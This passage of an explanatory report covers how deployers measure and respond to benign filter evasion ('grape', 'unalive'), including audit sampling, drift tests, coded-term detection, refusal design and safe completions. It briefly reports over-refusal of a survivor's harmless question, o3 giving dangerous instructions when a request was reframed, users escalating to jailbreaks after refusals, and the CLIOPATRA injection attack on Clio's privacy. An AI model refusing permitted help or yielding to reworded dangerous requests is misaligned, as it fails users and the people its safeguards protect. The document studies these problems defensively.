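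Comparing a platform before and after a code became popular wouldn't settle the question, because too much else changes. In September 2025, for example, China cracked down on online content that could harm teenagers. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* reports that the share of harmful videos in one of its simulated accounts fell from 14.64% in July to 2.90% in October. After a fall like that, a coded term would probably point to harmful content less often even if no harmless user had adopted it.

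A better test would change what harmless users do without changing the filter. Suppose a platform allows recovery posts to use a plain word, but many creators don't believe it. The platform could choose half of its language communities at random and tell recovery creators in those languages that they can use the plain word. It should randomize by language rather than by account, because creators copy one another and the message would spread to accounts that weren't meant to get it.

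Researchers would then sample posts in every language from before and after the message. The sample would include posts with the plain word and posts with the code, whether or not the filter had flagged them. People who didn't know which languages had received the message would label the posts. For eating disorders, they could use the categories in *Tied In on TikTok* (2026), which separate posts that promote the illness from posts about living with it and posts about recovery.

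If benign evasion had been hiding harmful posts that use the code, moderators with a fixed amount of time should find more harmful posts in the languages where harmless users returned to the plain word. They should find fewer if benign evasion had been helping moderators, because harmless posts would again surround the harmful ones that use the plain word. If harmful users borrow their codes from harmless ones, they should eventually use the code less too.

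The result would mean little if few creators believed the message. Harmful users might also hear about it and go back to the plain word, so the researchers would have to track them separately. The researchers would need the platform's cooperation throughout, because outsiders can't see posts that a filter has removed.

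## How can a deployer track these changes?

A deployer usually knows how many posts its filter flags and what share of those are harmful (the filter's precision). Neither number includes the harmful posts the filter misses, so precision can stay high while people move to words the filter doesn't recognise. Tracking this change requires collecting evidence that the filter doesn't produce by itself.

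### Reading what the filter let through

The only direct way to measure the harm a filter misses is to have reviewers read and label a random sample of the posts it let through. The share they label harmful estimates how common harm is among all the posts that passed.

Such audits require a lot of reviewing because harmful posts are rare. If 0.1% of the posts that pass the filter are harmful, reviewers who read 10,000 of them will find about 10, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate will run from roughly 5 to 18 per 10,000. If the next month's audit finds 20, the doubling could still be due to chance.

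An audit also gives an estimate of recall. A filter might catch 900 harmful posts and let through 97,120 posts, 100 of them harmful. The deployer doesn't know about those 100, but if it reads 10,000 of the passed posts and finds 10 harmful ones, it can estimate that the filter missed between about 50 and 180 and that recall is between 83% and 95%.

A random audit can find harm in any wording, as long as the reviewers recognise it. A reviewer who doesn't know that "grape" can stand for "rape" will miss the same threat that the filter missed. An audit of posts also can't count people who gave up and posted nothing.

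### Reading more of the suspicious posts

A deployer can learn more from the same number of reviews by dividing the posts that passed the filter into groups, called strata, and reading a larger share of the posts in the suspicious groups. For example, if a million posts passed and 50,000 of them contain a suspected coded term or scored just below the filter's threshold, the deployer could put those 50,000 in their own stratum.

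| | Posts that passed | Posts reviewed | Harmful posts found | Posts that each reviewed post represents | Estimated harmful posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 50,000 | 2,000 | 30 | 25 | 750 |
| Other | 950,000 | 8,000 | 2 | about 119 | 238 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 32 | | 988 |

To estimate prevalence, the deployer has to weight each harmful post found by the number of posts it represents. This gives 988 harmful posts, or about 0.1%, with a confidence interval about 30% narrower than that of a simple random sample of the same size. Dividing the 32 harmful posts found by the 10,000 reviewed would give 0.32%, which is far too high because the reviewers read so many suspicious posts.

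The gain depends on most of the harmful posts being in the suspicious group. The deployer still has to read posts from the other group, because codes nobody has noticed will be there. One more harmful post found in that group would raise the estimate by 119.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible version that Pinterest has run every day for over a year. A post's chance of entering the sample rises with its number of views and with a risk score from Pinterest's safety models, so the method needs no fixed groups. The final estimate corrects for these unequal chances. Compared with sampling by views alone, adding the risk score raised the share of violating posts in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. Pinterest estimates the share of views that went to violating content,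 so a violating post counts for more if more people saw it.

The risk scores come from models that may misread new disguises. In Dobi and colleagues' simulations, making the scores much less accurate widened the confidence interval by 63% but left the estimates almost unbiased, so poor scores make the audit less precise without making it systematically wrong. Relying on the scores too heavily, by raising them to the fourth power, made the interval about three times as wide as with the plain scores.

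A large language model labels most of Pinterest's sample, which cuts the cost by more than a factor of ten. At low prevalence, the main danger is the model's false positives. If 0.1% of views go to harmful posts and the model wrongly labels 0.1% of the rest as harmful, about half of its harmful labels are mistakes. A standard formula corrects for this:

*h* = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Here *h* is the true prevalence, *m* is the prevalence the model measured, *f* is its false positive rate and *r* is its recall. If the model measures a prevalence of 0.19% and has a false positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 90%, the true prevalence is about 0.1%.

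The correction works only if *f* and *r* are right for the posts in the sample. A model might catch 90% of plainly worded threats but only half of those in a new code, and an old accuracy test wouldn't show the difference. Pinterest therefore also sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers.

### Has the mix of text changed?

Drift statistics are much cheaper than audits because they need no labels. The best known is the population stability index (PSI), which is common in credit scoring. The deployer sorts text into categories and compares each category's share in an earlier period, *q*, with its share now, *p*. It then adds up the results for all the categories:

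PSI = Σ (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p* / *q*)

The index is zero if no share has changed. By convention, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, and a value above 0.25 means a substantial one. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) traces this convention to a book on credit scoring.

Suppose disguised text rises from 1% to 4% of all posts. With two categories, disguised and ordinary, the index is

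(0.04 − 0.01) × ln(0.04 / 0.01) + (0.96 − 0.99) × ln(0.96 / 0.99) ≈ 0.0416 + 0.0009 = 0.0425

That is less than half the usual alarm level, so a fourfold rise could go unnoticed. Disguised text would have to reach about 6.3% of posts to set off the alarm.

In *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, Ba (2026) points out that the customary cut-offs have no statistical justification, because the chance of a false alarm depends on the number of posts and categories. A better test multiplies the index by *nm*/(*n* + *m*), where *n* and *m* are the numbers of posts from the two periods, and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution. With 10,000 posts from each period, the result in the example is about 213. For two categories, any result above 3.84 is statistically significant at the 5% level, so this test would easily detect the rise.

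With enough posts, though, the test detects changes too small to matter. Given a million posts from each period, a rise from 1% to 1.03% would be significant. The test also assumes that posts are independent, which isn't true when thousands of people copy the same joke.

New codes can also make the index infinite, because the formula divides by zero if a category was empty in the earlier period. For small categories, Ba recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that stays finite. But somebody still has to decide in advance what counts as disguised. If the deployer uses a list of known disguised spellings, a new one will be counted as ordinary text.

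A deployer can look for change without such categories by training a classifier to tell old text from new. The deployer labels last year's posts "old" and this month's "new", trains the classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. If it does no better than guessing, it has found no change. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) gives a formal definition that fits this idea. A stream of data drifts if the data and the time of observation are not statistically independent, which here means that a post's content gives some clue to its date.

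In the example, a classifier that used only whether each post was disguised would identify the post's period correctly 51.5% of the time. The difference from chance is small, but with 10,000 test posts from each period it is more than four standard errors. The deployer can then look at which words helped the classifier most. Many will be the names of new films, songs and politicians, so someone has to sort through them.

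Neither the index nor the classifier shows whether the correct labels have changed. If people write "grape" as often as before but more of them mean "rape", an index based on word counts stays at zero. A classifier that uses context might detect the word's new surroundings, but it couldn't establish that the posts now break a rule.

### Finding new coded terms

The simplest way to find a coded term is to look for words whose use suddenly rises. This works best for a new word such as "unalive", which starts from almost nothing, and works badly for an old word that gains a new meaning. If 5,000 posts a day mention grapes and people add 50 more that use the word as a code, the daily total rises by only 1%.

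Another approach is to look for words that appear where a known word would normally be. Older methods represent each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, based on the words that tend to appear near it. They search for words whose vectors are similar to that of, say, "heroin". But these methods give each word only one vector, which mainly reflects its most common meaning. Most people who write "ice" mean frozen water, so its use for methamphetamine is hard to detect.

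Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, got around this with a masked language model, a program trained to guess missing words. They used BERT, an early language model from Google. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect sentences that contain a known drug name, and hide the name.
2. Ask the model to fill each gap, and discard the sentence if none of its first five guesses is a known drug name. "Why is it so hard to find ___?" would probably fail this test, because almost anything could fill the gap.
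3. Add up the probability that the model gives each word across the remaining sentences, and rank the words by their totals.

The researchers tried this on about 1.27 million Reddit posts, mostly from forums about drugs, dark-web markets and Bitcoin. Five of the method's top ten suggestions and 36 of its top 100 were on a list of drug slang from the US Drug Enforcement Administration. The true success rate was higher, because some of the other suggestions were real slang missing from the list. A second program was used to identify which of 33 drugs each term meant. Its first guess was right 20% of the time, compared with 3% for random guessing.

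The method could rank only words already in BERT's vocabulary, so it could find "ice" but would usually miss a new respelling. It also produced many false matches when the researchers tried it on racial slurs. They didn't test whether its suggestions helped moderators.

It did far worse on more varied text. In *Making FETCH! Happen*, Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) gave several methods some known dog whistles and had them search seven million tweets for others. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall but favours precision, the masked-language-model methods scored below 1. The paper's own system, which added newer language models, reached 4.6 at best. One version found 60% of the remaining dog whistles, but fewer than 1% of its suggestions were on the reference list. The methods missed dog whistles written as emoji, and newer terms were harder to find than older ones.

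The scoring was somewhat harsh, because a real dog whistle counted as a mistake if it wasn't on the list. But the task was easier than monitoring a real platform, because the researchers had made sure that a million of the seven million tweets contained a listed term.

Later methods rely more on context. *Covering Cracks in Content Moderation* (2025) describes a detector for drug jargon that handles unfamiliar terms better than earlier methods. On the TikTok and Bluesky posts that Firoozfar and colleagues collected, two methods based on word vectors were right 51.5% and 58.6% of the time, far less often than GPT-5.4. Always answering "not coded" would have been right about 55% of the time.

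Large language models can sometimes recognise a code they have never seen. In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) replaced the slang in 80 tweets about opioids and 80 unrelated tweets with names of Pokémon characters. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, recognised an average of 59% of the opioid tweets, and 98% of the tweets they flagged were about opioids. One of the two word lists in the same test caught 10% of the opioid tweets, and the other caught none.

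A test with 80 unrelated tweets can't show how many false alarms the models would raise in ordinary traffic, where opioid posts are much rarer. Another of the researchers' tests was closer to those conditions, with only 28 opioid posts among 5,895 real tweets containing "smack". GPT-5 flagged 30 tweets, including 25 of the 28, and the human annotator was unsure about the other five flagged tweets.

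A recall of 59% is enough to discover a new term, because the model doesn't have to catch every use. If 20 posts in a sample contain the term, the model might flag 12, and a moderator who sees the same odd word 12 times can search for the rest. The moderator should then read a random sample of posts with the term before deciding how to treat it. Sasse and colleagues warn that such tools could expose coded language that protects activists or marginalised groups.

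### Messages that come back altered

A deployer can also compare each blocked message with what the same person sends over the next few minutes, and count the cases in which a similar message passes. It can find respellings by counting changed letters, and paraphrases by comparing sentence vectors. The deployer should also join consecutive messages to catch the split messages common on Roblox.

Some matches will have nothing to do with the filter, because people repeat themselves in chats and reword questions to chatbots after poor answers. To allow for this, the deployer can make the same comparison for messages that the filter didn't block. Suppose 1,400 of 10,000 blocked messages are soon followed by a similar message that passes, compared with 200 of 10,000 unblocked ones. Then about 1,200 of the blocks, or 12%, seem to have led someone to reword a message and get it past the filter.

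This count doesn't show whether those people meant harm. To find out, reviewers have to read a random sample of the pairs, with enough of the conversation to understand them. The table gives invented results for 300 pairs.

| What the reviewers found | Pairs in the sample | Estimate for all 1,400 |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless message in new wording | 195 | 910 |
| A harmful message in new wording | 45 | 210 |
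| The writer had removed the harmful part | 15 | 70 |
| The two messages were unrelated | 45 | 210 |

The filter wrongly blocked the original message in the first row and wrongly passed the altered one in the second. Both errors look the same in the log, so if the total doubled, the deployer couldn't tell whether its filter had become too strict or too easy to evade. The deployer can't use the filter to sort the pairs either, because the filter has already misjudged one message in every pair from these two rows. The sample's estimate of 210 harmful pairs is rough, with a 95% interval of about 150 to 270.

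The measure misses everyone who disguises a word before the filter has blocked anything, which probably includes most people who write "unalive" on TikTok. It also misses people who switch accounts, go to another chatbot or give up. It therefore works better for game chats and chatbots, where people learn of a block at once, than for video platforms.

### Testing filters on posts from different dates

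Audits gradually give the deployer a collection of dated, labelled posts, which it should keep in separate test sets, such as one for each month. If it split the posts at random, the same new term would appear in both the training and the test data, and the test wouldn't show how the filter handles a term it has never seen. Training on posts up to June and testing on those from July, August and September avoids this. Piet and colleagues used dated data this way to test their unchanged jailbreak detector.

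The deployer should record recall and the false positive rate each month because, unlike precision and F1, they don't depend on the base rate. Running an older version of the filter on the same sets helps explain a decline. If both versions do worse on September's posts than on July's, the posts have probably become harder to classify. If only the new version does worse, the update is the more likely cause.

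Each test set needs plenty of harmful posts. If a set contains 100 and the filter catches 90, its true recall could be from about 83% to 94%. Random audits find only about 10 harmful posts in 10,000, so many of the examples have to come from the suspicious groups, and the deployer must keep their sampling weights. It can't use only posts that the filter flagged, because the filter would then appear to miss nothing.

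A deployer can also use dated posts to detect concept drift. Reviewers relabel a sample of old posts according to current rules and meanings, without seeing the original labels. Suppose 8% of the labels change. Some of that is ordinary disagreement, which the deployer can estimate by having recent posts labelled twice. If those labels differ 5% of the time, changes in rules or meanings account for only about 3 percentage points. To check a word such as "grape", reviewers would need a sample of posts that contain it, because a general sample would include too few.

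### Finding patterns in private conversations

Reading random samples is harder to justify for chatbot conversations, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, jobs and relationships. Anthropic built Clio to study conversations with its chatbot Claude without having staff read them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024, *Clio*). A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any description that still contains private information. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

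Anthropic used Clio to look for mistakes by its safety classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, and the researchers compared each group's average rating with how often the classifiers had flagged it. Groups with many flags but low ratings were probably false positives. They included requests for help with CVs, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* creatures. The probable false negatives were groups with high ratings but few flags. These included translations of sexually explicit text, which the classifiers often failed to flag, and a group of unrestricted role-plays on sensitive themes, of which they flagged only 31%.

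Anthropic didn't apply Clio's strongest privacy protections to safety work like this. It switched off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and let a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts.

A deployer could repeat the comparison every month and look for groups in which flags fall while the ratings stay high. Because Clio groups conversations by meaning, it can put together differently worded versions of the same request. But a summary that replaces the user's "unalive" with "suicide" hides the new word, so Clio is poorly suited to finding new spellings. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that it can misinterpret slang and won't find rare behaviour. The ratings come from another language model, which may miss the same things as the classifiers.

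Grouping preserves broad patterns. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) found that analysing Clio's groups gave similar results to analysing individual conversations for questions such as how much different occupations use Claude. A new coded term is a much finer detail, so grouping may not preserve it.

Clio's protections may also be weaker than they seem. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the system using invented medical conversations. They added conversations designed to be grouped with a target's and to make the model reveal the target's illness in its description of the group. Knowing only the person's age, gender and one symptom, they could extract the medical history in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic, which now calls the system Anthropic Insights, opened it to some outside researchers in August 2026 and reported that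 a third-party audit had failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider outsiders who add conversations to exploit the published results.

*Urania* (2025) describes a similar system with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy, which limits how much any single conversation can affect the published results. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies it to people's requests for AI-generated images. The guarantee makes new codes harder to find, because a term that appears in only a few conversations can barely affect the results.

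### What do published error rates show?

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish some of these measurements. According to the European Commission, their reports should include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation. The Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) explains that the first reports in a standard format were due in late February 2026 and that the largest platforms must report twice a year. The format also includes the number of complaints that led a platform to reverse its decision, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*.

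TikTok reported 112 million removals in the EU for the second half of 2025, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Global Dating Insights reported that automated systems acted on 93.8% of the violating content without human review, and that later checks confirmed 97.6% of those decisions. If both percentages apply to all 112 million removals, the systems wrongly removed about 2.5 million items in six months.

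The 97.6% is an estimate of precision, and its reliability depends on how TikTok chose which decisions to check. A random sample would give a fair estimate. Checking only the decisions that users appealed, and counting the rest as correct, would make the systems look more accurate than they are. The figure doesn't cover harmful posts that TikTok never acted on.

Outside complaints provide a little evidence about those posts. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that settles disputes between users and six large platforms, including TikTok, Instagram and YouTube (*Transparency Report*, 2026). It accepts complaints about harmful posts that a platform left up as well as about removals. But somebody has to notice such a post, understand it and complain, which is least likely when the post is in code.

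Users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms themselves under the Act, and platforms have reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission. That rate is much higher than TikTok's figure, but the two are compatible because the 30% covers many platforms and only decisions that users appealed. People are more likely to appeal when they think a decision was wrong, so the 30% overstates the error rate for moderation as a whole.

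Appeals data also omit many people who evade filters harmlessly. If a sex educator's video is removed and she reposts it with "seggs" in the caption instead of appealing, the original removal never appears among the reversed decisions.

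## How should a deployer respond when harmless users evade its filter?

Suppose a platform tries to stop threats by removing every post that contains the word "rape", so a survivor of sexual assault writes "grape" instead. Of the 10,000 posts that contain "grape" each day, 9,000 are about fruit, 950 are harmless posts about sexual violence, and 50 are threats. The table compares the deployer's options, using invented figures.

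| Response | Threats caught, of 50 | Harmless posts removed, of 9,950 | Does the survivor still have a reason to disguise her words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave "grape" alone | 0 | 0 | Yes, because the platform still blocks "rape" |
| Add "grape" to the block list | 50 | 9,950 | Yes, and she needs a new code |
| Change "grape" back to "rape" where it means that, then apply the block list | 50 | 950 | Yes, and she needs a new code |
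| Judge the whole conversation by a broad rule against discussing rape | 45 | 855 | Yes |
| Judge the whole conversation by a narrow rule against threats and abuse | 40 | 50 | Much less |
| Publish the narrow rule as well | 40, or fewer if it helps abusers | 50 | Less still, if she believes it |
| Offer appeals as well | 40 | 50, some restored later | Slightly less, if appeals are quick |

Adding a code to the block list makes sense only if the code has almost no innocent use. Converting the code back to the original word is safer, though how safe depends on the disguise. Hardly anyone types "r@pe" to mean something else, so software can restore the letter without checking the rest of the post. With "grape", the software has to check the context, or it will treat recipes as posts about rape. Even a correct conversion doesn't help a survivor if the filter then blocks any post containing "rape".

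Judging the whole conversation helps the survivor only if the rule allows her post. The broad rule catches five more threats than the narrow one but also removes 805 more harmless posts. A deployer should prefer it only if missing one threat is worse than removing 161 harmless posts. Someone mainly concerned with child safety might accept those removals, especially on a service for young children, where a missed message could put a child in danger. But the survivor may be a child too, and her post may be the first time she has told anyone. On such a service, the deployer could protect readers by hiding doubtful messages from other users, and send those messages to a trained reviewer so that the writer isn't ignored.

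### Filters that read a written policy

Until recently, a deployer usually had to relabel examples and retrain a classifier to narrow a rule. Some language models can now follow a policy written in the prompt. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) names two built for this purpose, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Mistral AI's Shieldstral. The deployer could write that people may describe sexual violence they have experienced, that "grape" sometimes means "rape", and that threats break the rule in either spelling. If users switched to another word, the deployer could update the policy the same day.

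*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models apply such a policy to real posts from the social network Bluesky. Team members labelled 4,000 posts by hand, including 1,000 drawn at random from the whole platform. The table gives results for the random posts when each model had Bluesky's roughly 3,000-word policy. The last row is Bluesky's own moderation system.

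| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 16% | 50% |
| Shieldstral | 7% | 96% |
| Bluesky's system | 100% | 12% |

Only about 27 of the random posts (2.7%) were harmful, so small differences in recall mean little. The differences in precision are more striking. Shieldstral caught nearly all the harmful posts but flagged about a third of the random posts. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on its own list of harms, did worse than the general-purpose model it was built from, even with Bluesky's policy in the prompt.

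Adding specific rules and exceptions to the policy's bare definitions led models to flag roughly half as many posts and raised their F1 by up to 25%. This is encouraging for the survivor, whose post needs such an exception. Showing the models past decisions instead of rules worked about as well for Gemini 3.5 but cost nearly three times as much.

The test doesn't show how these models would treat her post, though. Majumdar and colleagues didn't report results for coded terms separately, and the models judged each post without the surrounding conversation. Without that context, a reply such as "you'd deserve it" looks harmless.

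*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a comparison of filters for chatbots, reports much lower error rates. Qwen3Guard, a specialised classifier, caught 94.9% of harmful requests and flagged none of the harmless ones. The general-purpose gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5% and flagged 0.3%. But the comparison deliberately left out borderline requests, and a survivor's account of an assault is borderline for many filters. The Bluesky results are probably a better guide to how filters would treat her account.

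### Speed, money and consistency

A model that follows a prompted policy has to process the policy and then write a verdict, and some models also write out their reasoning first. *Iris Content Guard* points out that this takes a lot of computation even if the deployer stores the processed policy for reuse. Its classifier avoids that computation by learning one policy during training, but the deployer then can't change the rule by editing the prompt.

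In the Bluesky test, Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts with images per minute with the full policy and 61 with only the definitions. At the slower speed, one copy would take two weeks to read a million posts. Gemini 3.5 cost up to $49 for the 4,000 posts, or about $12,000 per million. Meta's policy is more than eight times as long as Bluesky's, so applying all of it would cost more.

Specialised classifiers are generally faster. When Waibl and colleagues tested filters on chatbots' answers, Qwen3Guard took 0.13 seconds per item and cost about 9 cents per thousand items. GPT-5.2 had almost the same accuracy but took 1.12 seconds and cost 95 cents. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) report that their even smaller *GLiGuard* has accuracy close to that of much larger classifiers, with up to 17 times less delay.

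A deployer could therefore run a cheap classifier on every post and send only the doubtful ones to a better model that is given the policy. This setup may miss new coded language. If the cheap classifier wasn't trained on examples of "grape" used as a code, it may give a threat containing the word such a low score that the better model never receives it. Sending the better model a small random sample of posts as well would help reveal such codes.

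Model decisions are more consistent than one might expect. Gemma 4 and another open model, Qwen 3.5, usually chose the same label for a post, and changing the amount of policy detail left 95–96% of a model's decisions unchanged. When the two models disagreed, two of the researchers often disagreed about which had made the better decision, so some of the inconsistency comes from the rules themselves. Still, overall consistency doesn't help a survivor whose post was acceptable last week but is removed after the deployer switches models.

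### Should the deployer publish the rule?

Platforms have a serious reason to keep their rules vague, since someone who knows exactly where the line is can write just short of it. The digital rights group EFF objects to this secrecy, but it exaggerates when it says content moderation is the only major field where people accept the argument "if I told you how it worked, it would stop working", since banks don't publish how they detect fraud either. EFF argues more convincingly that creators lose income when a filter buries their work by mistake, and that they can't follow instructions nobody gives them. It also describes Tracking Exposed, a group that asked users to install browser plugins so it could measure what platforms promote and hide.

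A deployer can explain its rule without revealing how its detector works, though both sides tend to treat the two as one secret. The survivor needs to know that she may describe an assault in plain words, but she doesn't need the classifier's threshold or its list of suspicious terms, which would be far more useful to an abuser. Telling everyone that threats are forbidden and survivors' accounts are allowed gives an abuser little that he couldn't have guessed.

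Secrecy also works less well against people willing to experiment. According to Reason (2025), many users have worked out what platforms penalise even though the policies are opaque. An abuser can test wordings from spare accounts. A survivor with one account and an established audience has more to lose from a wrong guess, so she is likely to be too cautious. PBS describes creators who say "blink in lio" instead of "link in bio" because they believe TikTok suppresses links to other platforms.

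This reasoning is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The formal models give conflicting results on secrecy, and none of the studies here compares abuse on a platform before and after it published a rule. Zhao's findings about Chinese creators also suggest that harmless users may keep disguising their words after a rule is published. People are more likely to believe a rule when they see plainly worded posts stay up, so the deployer has to fix the filter before it publishes the rule.

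Appeals can correct some of the remaining mistakes. If a survivor wins her appeal, the deployer restores her post and gains a correctly labelled example of the kind its filter gets wrong. But appeals don't catch the threats a filter misses, and someone who has just described an assault has to argue with the company that removed her account of it. Reposting with "grape" in place of "rape" is quicker. For appeals to be a practical alternative, they would have to take minutes, and the deployer would have to apply each result to similar posts so that survivors don't each have to appeal.

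### Partial answers from chatbots

A chatbot has more options than a social media filter because it can answer part of a request. Suppose the survivor asks a chatbot whether a drug could explain the gaps in her memory of the night she was "graped". A cautious model might refuse because the question resembles one that somebody planning an assault might ask. A partial answer could explain that sedatives and alcohol can both cause memory loss, that tests can detect a drug only for a limited time, and where she could get tested. It would leave out doses and ways of hiding a drug, which she doesn't need.

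OpenAI trained GPT-5 with this approach, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) call safe completions in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Its earlier models were trained to comply or refuse based mainly on the prompt. One of them, o3, gave full instructions for igniting a firework compound from a distance when the question sounded like an engineering exercise, but refused when the same question was put more bluntly. With that kind of training, people who find the right wording can get an answer whatever their purpose.

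With safe completions, the model learns to judge its own answer instead. During training, each answer receives a score from 0 to 1 for safety, *s*, and another for helpfulness, *h*, and its reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*

A detailed but dangerous answer with a safety score of 0 gets a reward of 0. A fully safe bare refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.1 gets 0.1, while an equally safe partial answer with a helpfulness score of 0.6 gets 0.6, so the model learns to give what help it can. The helpfulness score is also higher when the model can't do what the user asked but explains why clearly or offers a useful alternative.

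OpenAI narrowed its rule on wrongdoing at the same time. Previously, the model was supposed to refuse any prompt that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new rule depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may describe common methods of car theft in general terms but not give detailed guidance. It still refuses someone who states a clear intention to cause harm.

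### Does a looser rule help malicious users?

The strongest objection to loosening a rule is that abusers benefit too. Some of the most relevant evidence comes from Yuan and colleagues, who compared two versions of a model that were meant to differ only in their safety training. One was trained to refuse and the other to give safe completions. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion version was safer when the user's purpose was unclear and about as safe when it was malicious. Human reviewers also compared the two versions' answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal version's, and found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons, against 30% for the refusal version.

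On malicious prompts about illegal acts, the new version gave unsafe answers slightly more often, although the researchers think the additional failures were less severe. OpenAI was also testing its own method, and it used existing prompts that nobody had written in response to the new training. The experiment shows that a narrower rule need not make a model less safe on the requests it already receives, but it can't show how abusers would adapt. Someone who learns that the model will give general answers might ask for several and try to assemble the details.

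For social media, the right response probably depends on whether the text itself reveals the harm. A threat is still a threat if its writer claims to be a survivor, so an exception for testimony gives people who make threats little to exploit. An exception for reclaimed slurs is riskier, because anyone can claim to belong to the group a slur targets.

### How do people judge different refusals?

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared ways of saying no in *Let Them Down Easy!*. Their 480 participants, all in the United States, each rated eight exchanges with a chatbot, for a total of 3,840 ratings. Every question was neutrally worded, but participants received a harmless or malicious reason for asking it and had to imagine that it was their own. The reply was one of five kinds:

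- a bare refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- a refusal with an offer of related information
- a general answer that left out anything specific enough to act on
- a full answer

Participants liked full answers best, even when their imagined purpose was malicious. Of the other replies, the general answer did best by a wide margin. Its negative effect on measures such as satisfaction and helpfulness was less than half that of a bare refusal, which did worst. Replies that gave a reason or offered related information fell in between. The ratings depended most on whether the reply matched what the participant expected, and the participant's imagined motive made almost no difference.

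The result about motives is the least certain, because the researchers couldn't check whether people stayed in their roles. Participants also read prepared replies to single questions, so the study didn't cover long conversations or questions that matter to the person asking.

The general answer that participants preferred could also mislead the survivor. Zheng and colleagues designed it to seem cooperative without disclosing that anything was withheld, so the survivor might think it was complete and stop looking. Safe completions can avoid this by saying what the model won't provide. One user in Tang and colleagues' study preferred blunt refusals for a similar reason.

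Models seldom gave general answers of this kind when Zheng and colleagues tested nine of them, and the automated graders that developers use in training often ranked such answers last. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) later sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, and only 4% of the replies gave part of what the user had asked for. That figure isn't directly comparable with Zheng's results, because the researchers counted a reply that gave only safe alternative information as a refusal. Most of the models usually justified a refusal by calling the request harmful or wrong. This is more worrying for the survivor, because if the model has misread her question, such a refusal implies that she did something shameful by asking it.

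### Do better refusals stop people trying again?

A refusal that people rate more highly might also give them less reason to reword the request, but there is little evidence for this. Across 13 groups of chat logs, Kireyev found that 58% of the non-empty messages people sent right after a refusal repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% escalated to jailbreak-style tactics. But the study measures the effect of refusing, without separating out the effect of the refusal's wording.

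With a version of GPT-4 Turbo, users were 16.6 percentage points less likely to continue after a short refusal and 9.6 points less likely after a long one. In the unusually persistent group of GPT-3.5 conversations, the extra persistence followed short, standard refusals. Longer refusals may have discouraged repeated attempts, but the model also determined which requests received them, so differences between the requests could explain the result.

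*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that when a chatbot repeated a refusal word for word, users either escalated or stopped. It recommends acknowledging the person's position and offering a next step. *ALTSTEER* (2026) is a method for adding explanations and constructive alternatives while keeping the refusal.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people each rate 18 replies from an AI system that refused often, seldom or never. Giving a reason made people more satisfied with refusals when these were rare, but not when they were frequent. The system refused because it lacked reliable information, not for safety, and the researchers measured people's satisfaction, not whether they tried again. Still, a deployer whose chatbot often refuses harmless questions probably can't solve the problem by explaining the refusals.

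A deployer could test different refusal wordings by randomly varying them for real users and counting how many send the same request again. It would also need to count the people who leave. Otherwise, a refusal so unpleasant that a user closed the chat would look like a success.

### Should users simply say the word?

Some writers think the users should change. In a 2024 column for *The Alpena News*, a Michigan newspaper, Marasco argues that algospeak often doesn't work and that words lose their force as people keep replacing them. Dash argues more fiercely in the October 2026 essay on "unalive", written partly because people discussing a Cornell University rape case online routinely wrote "grape", "r*pe" or a grape emoji. Dash objects to changing words to please a platform and wants people to say what they mean, even if that takes courage and some sacrifice. The essay doesn't object to content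 warnings, abbreviations such as "SA", or people softening a painful subject for their own sake.

If enough harmless users did this, moderators would benefit as well as readers. In the example, once all 950 harmless posts about sexual violence used "rape" again, nearly every remaining "grape" post that wasn't about fruit would be a threat.

The first survivor to write plainly alone risks losing her post, while everyone shares the benefit. She also can't tell whether the filter would actually remove it. The deployer can check this, and it can remove the risk by allowing her post before asking her to change how she writes.
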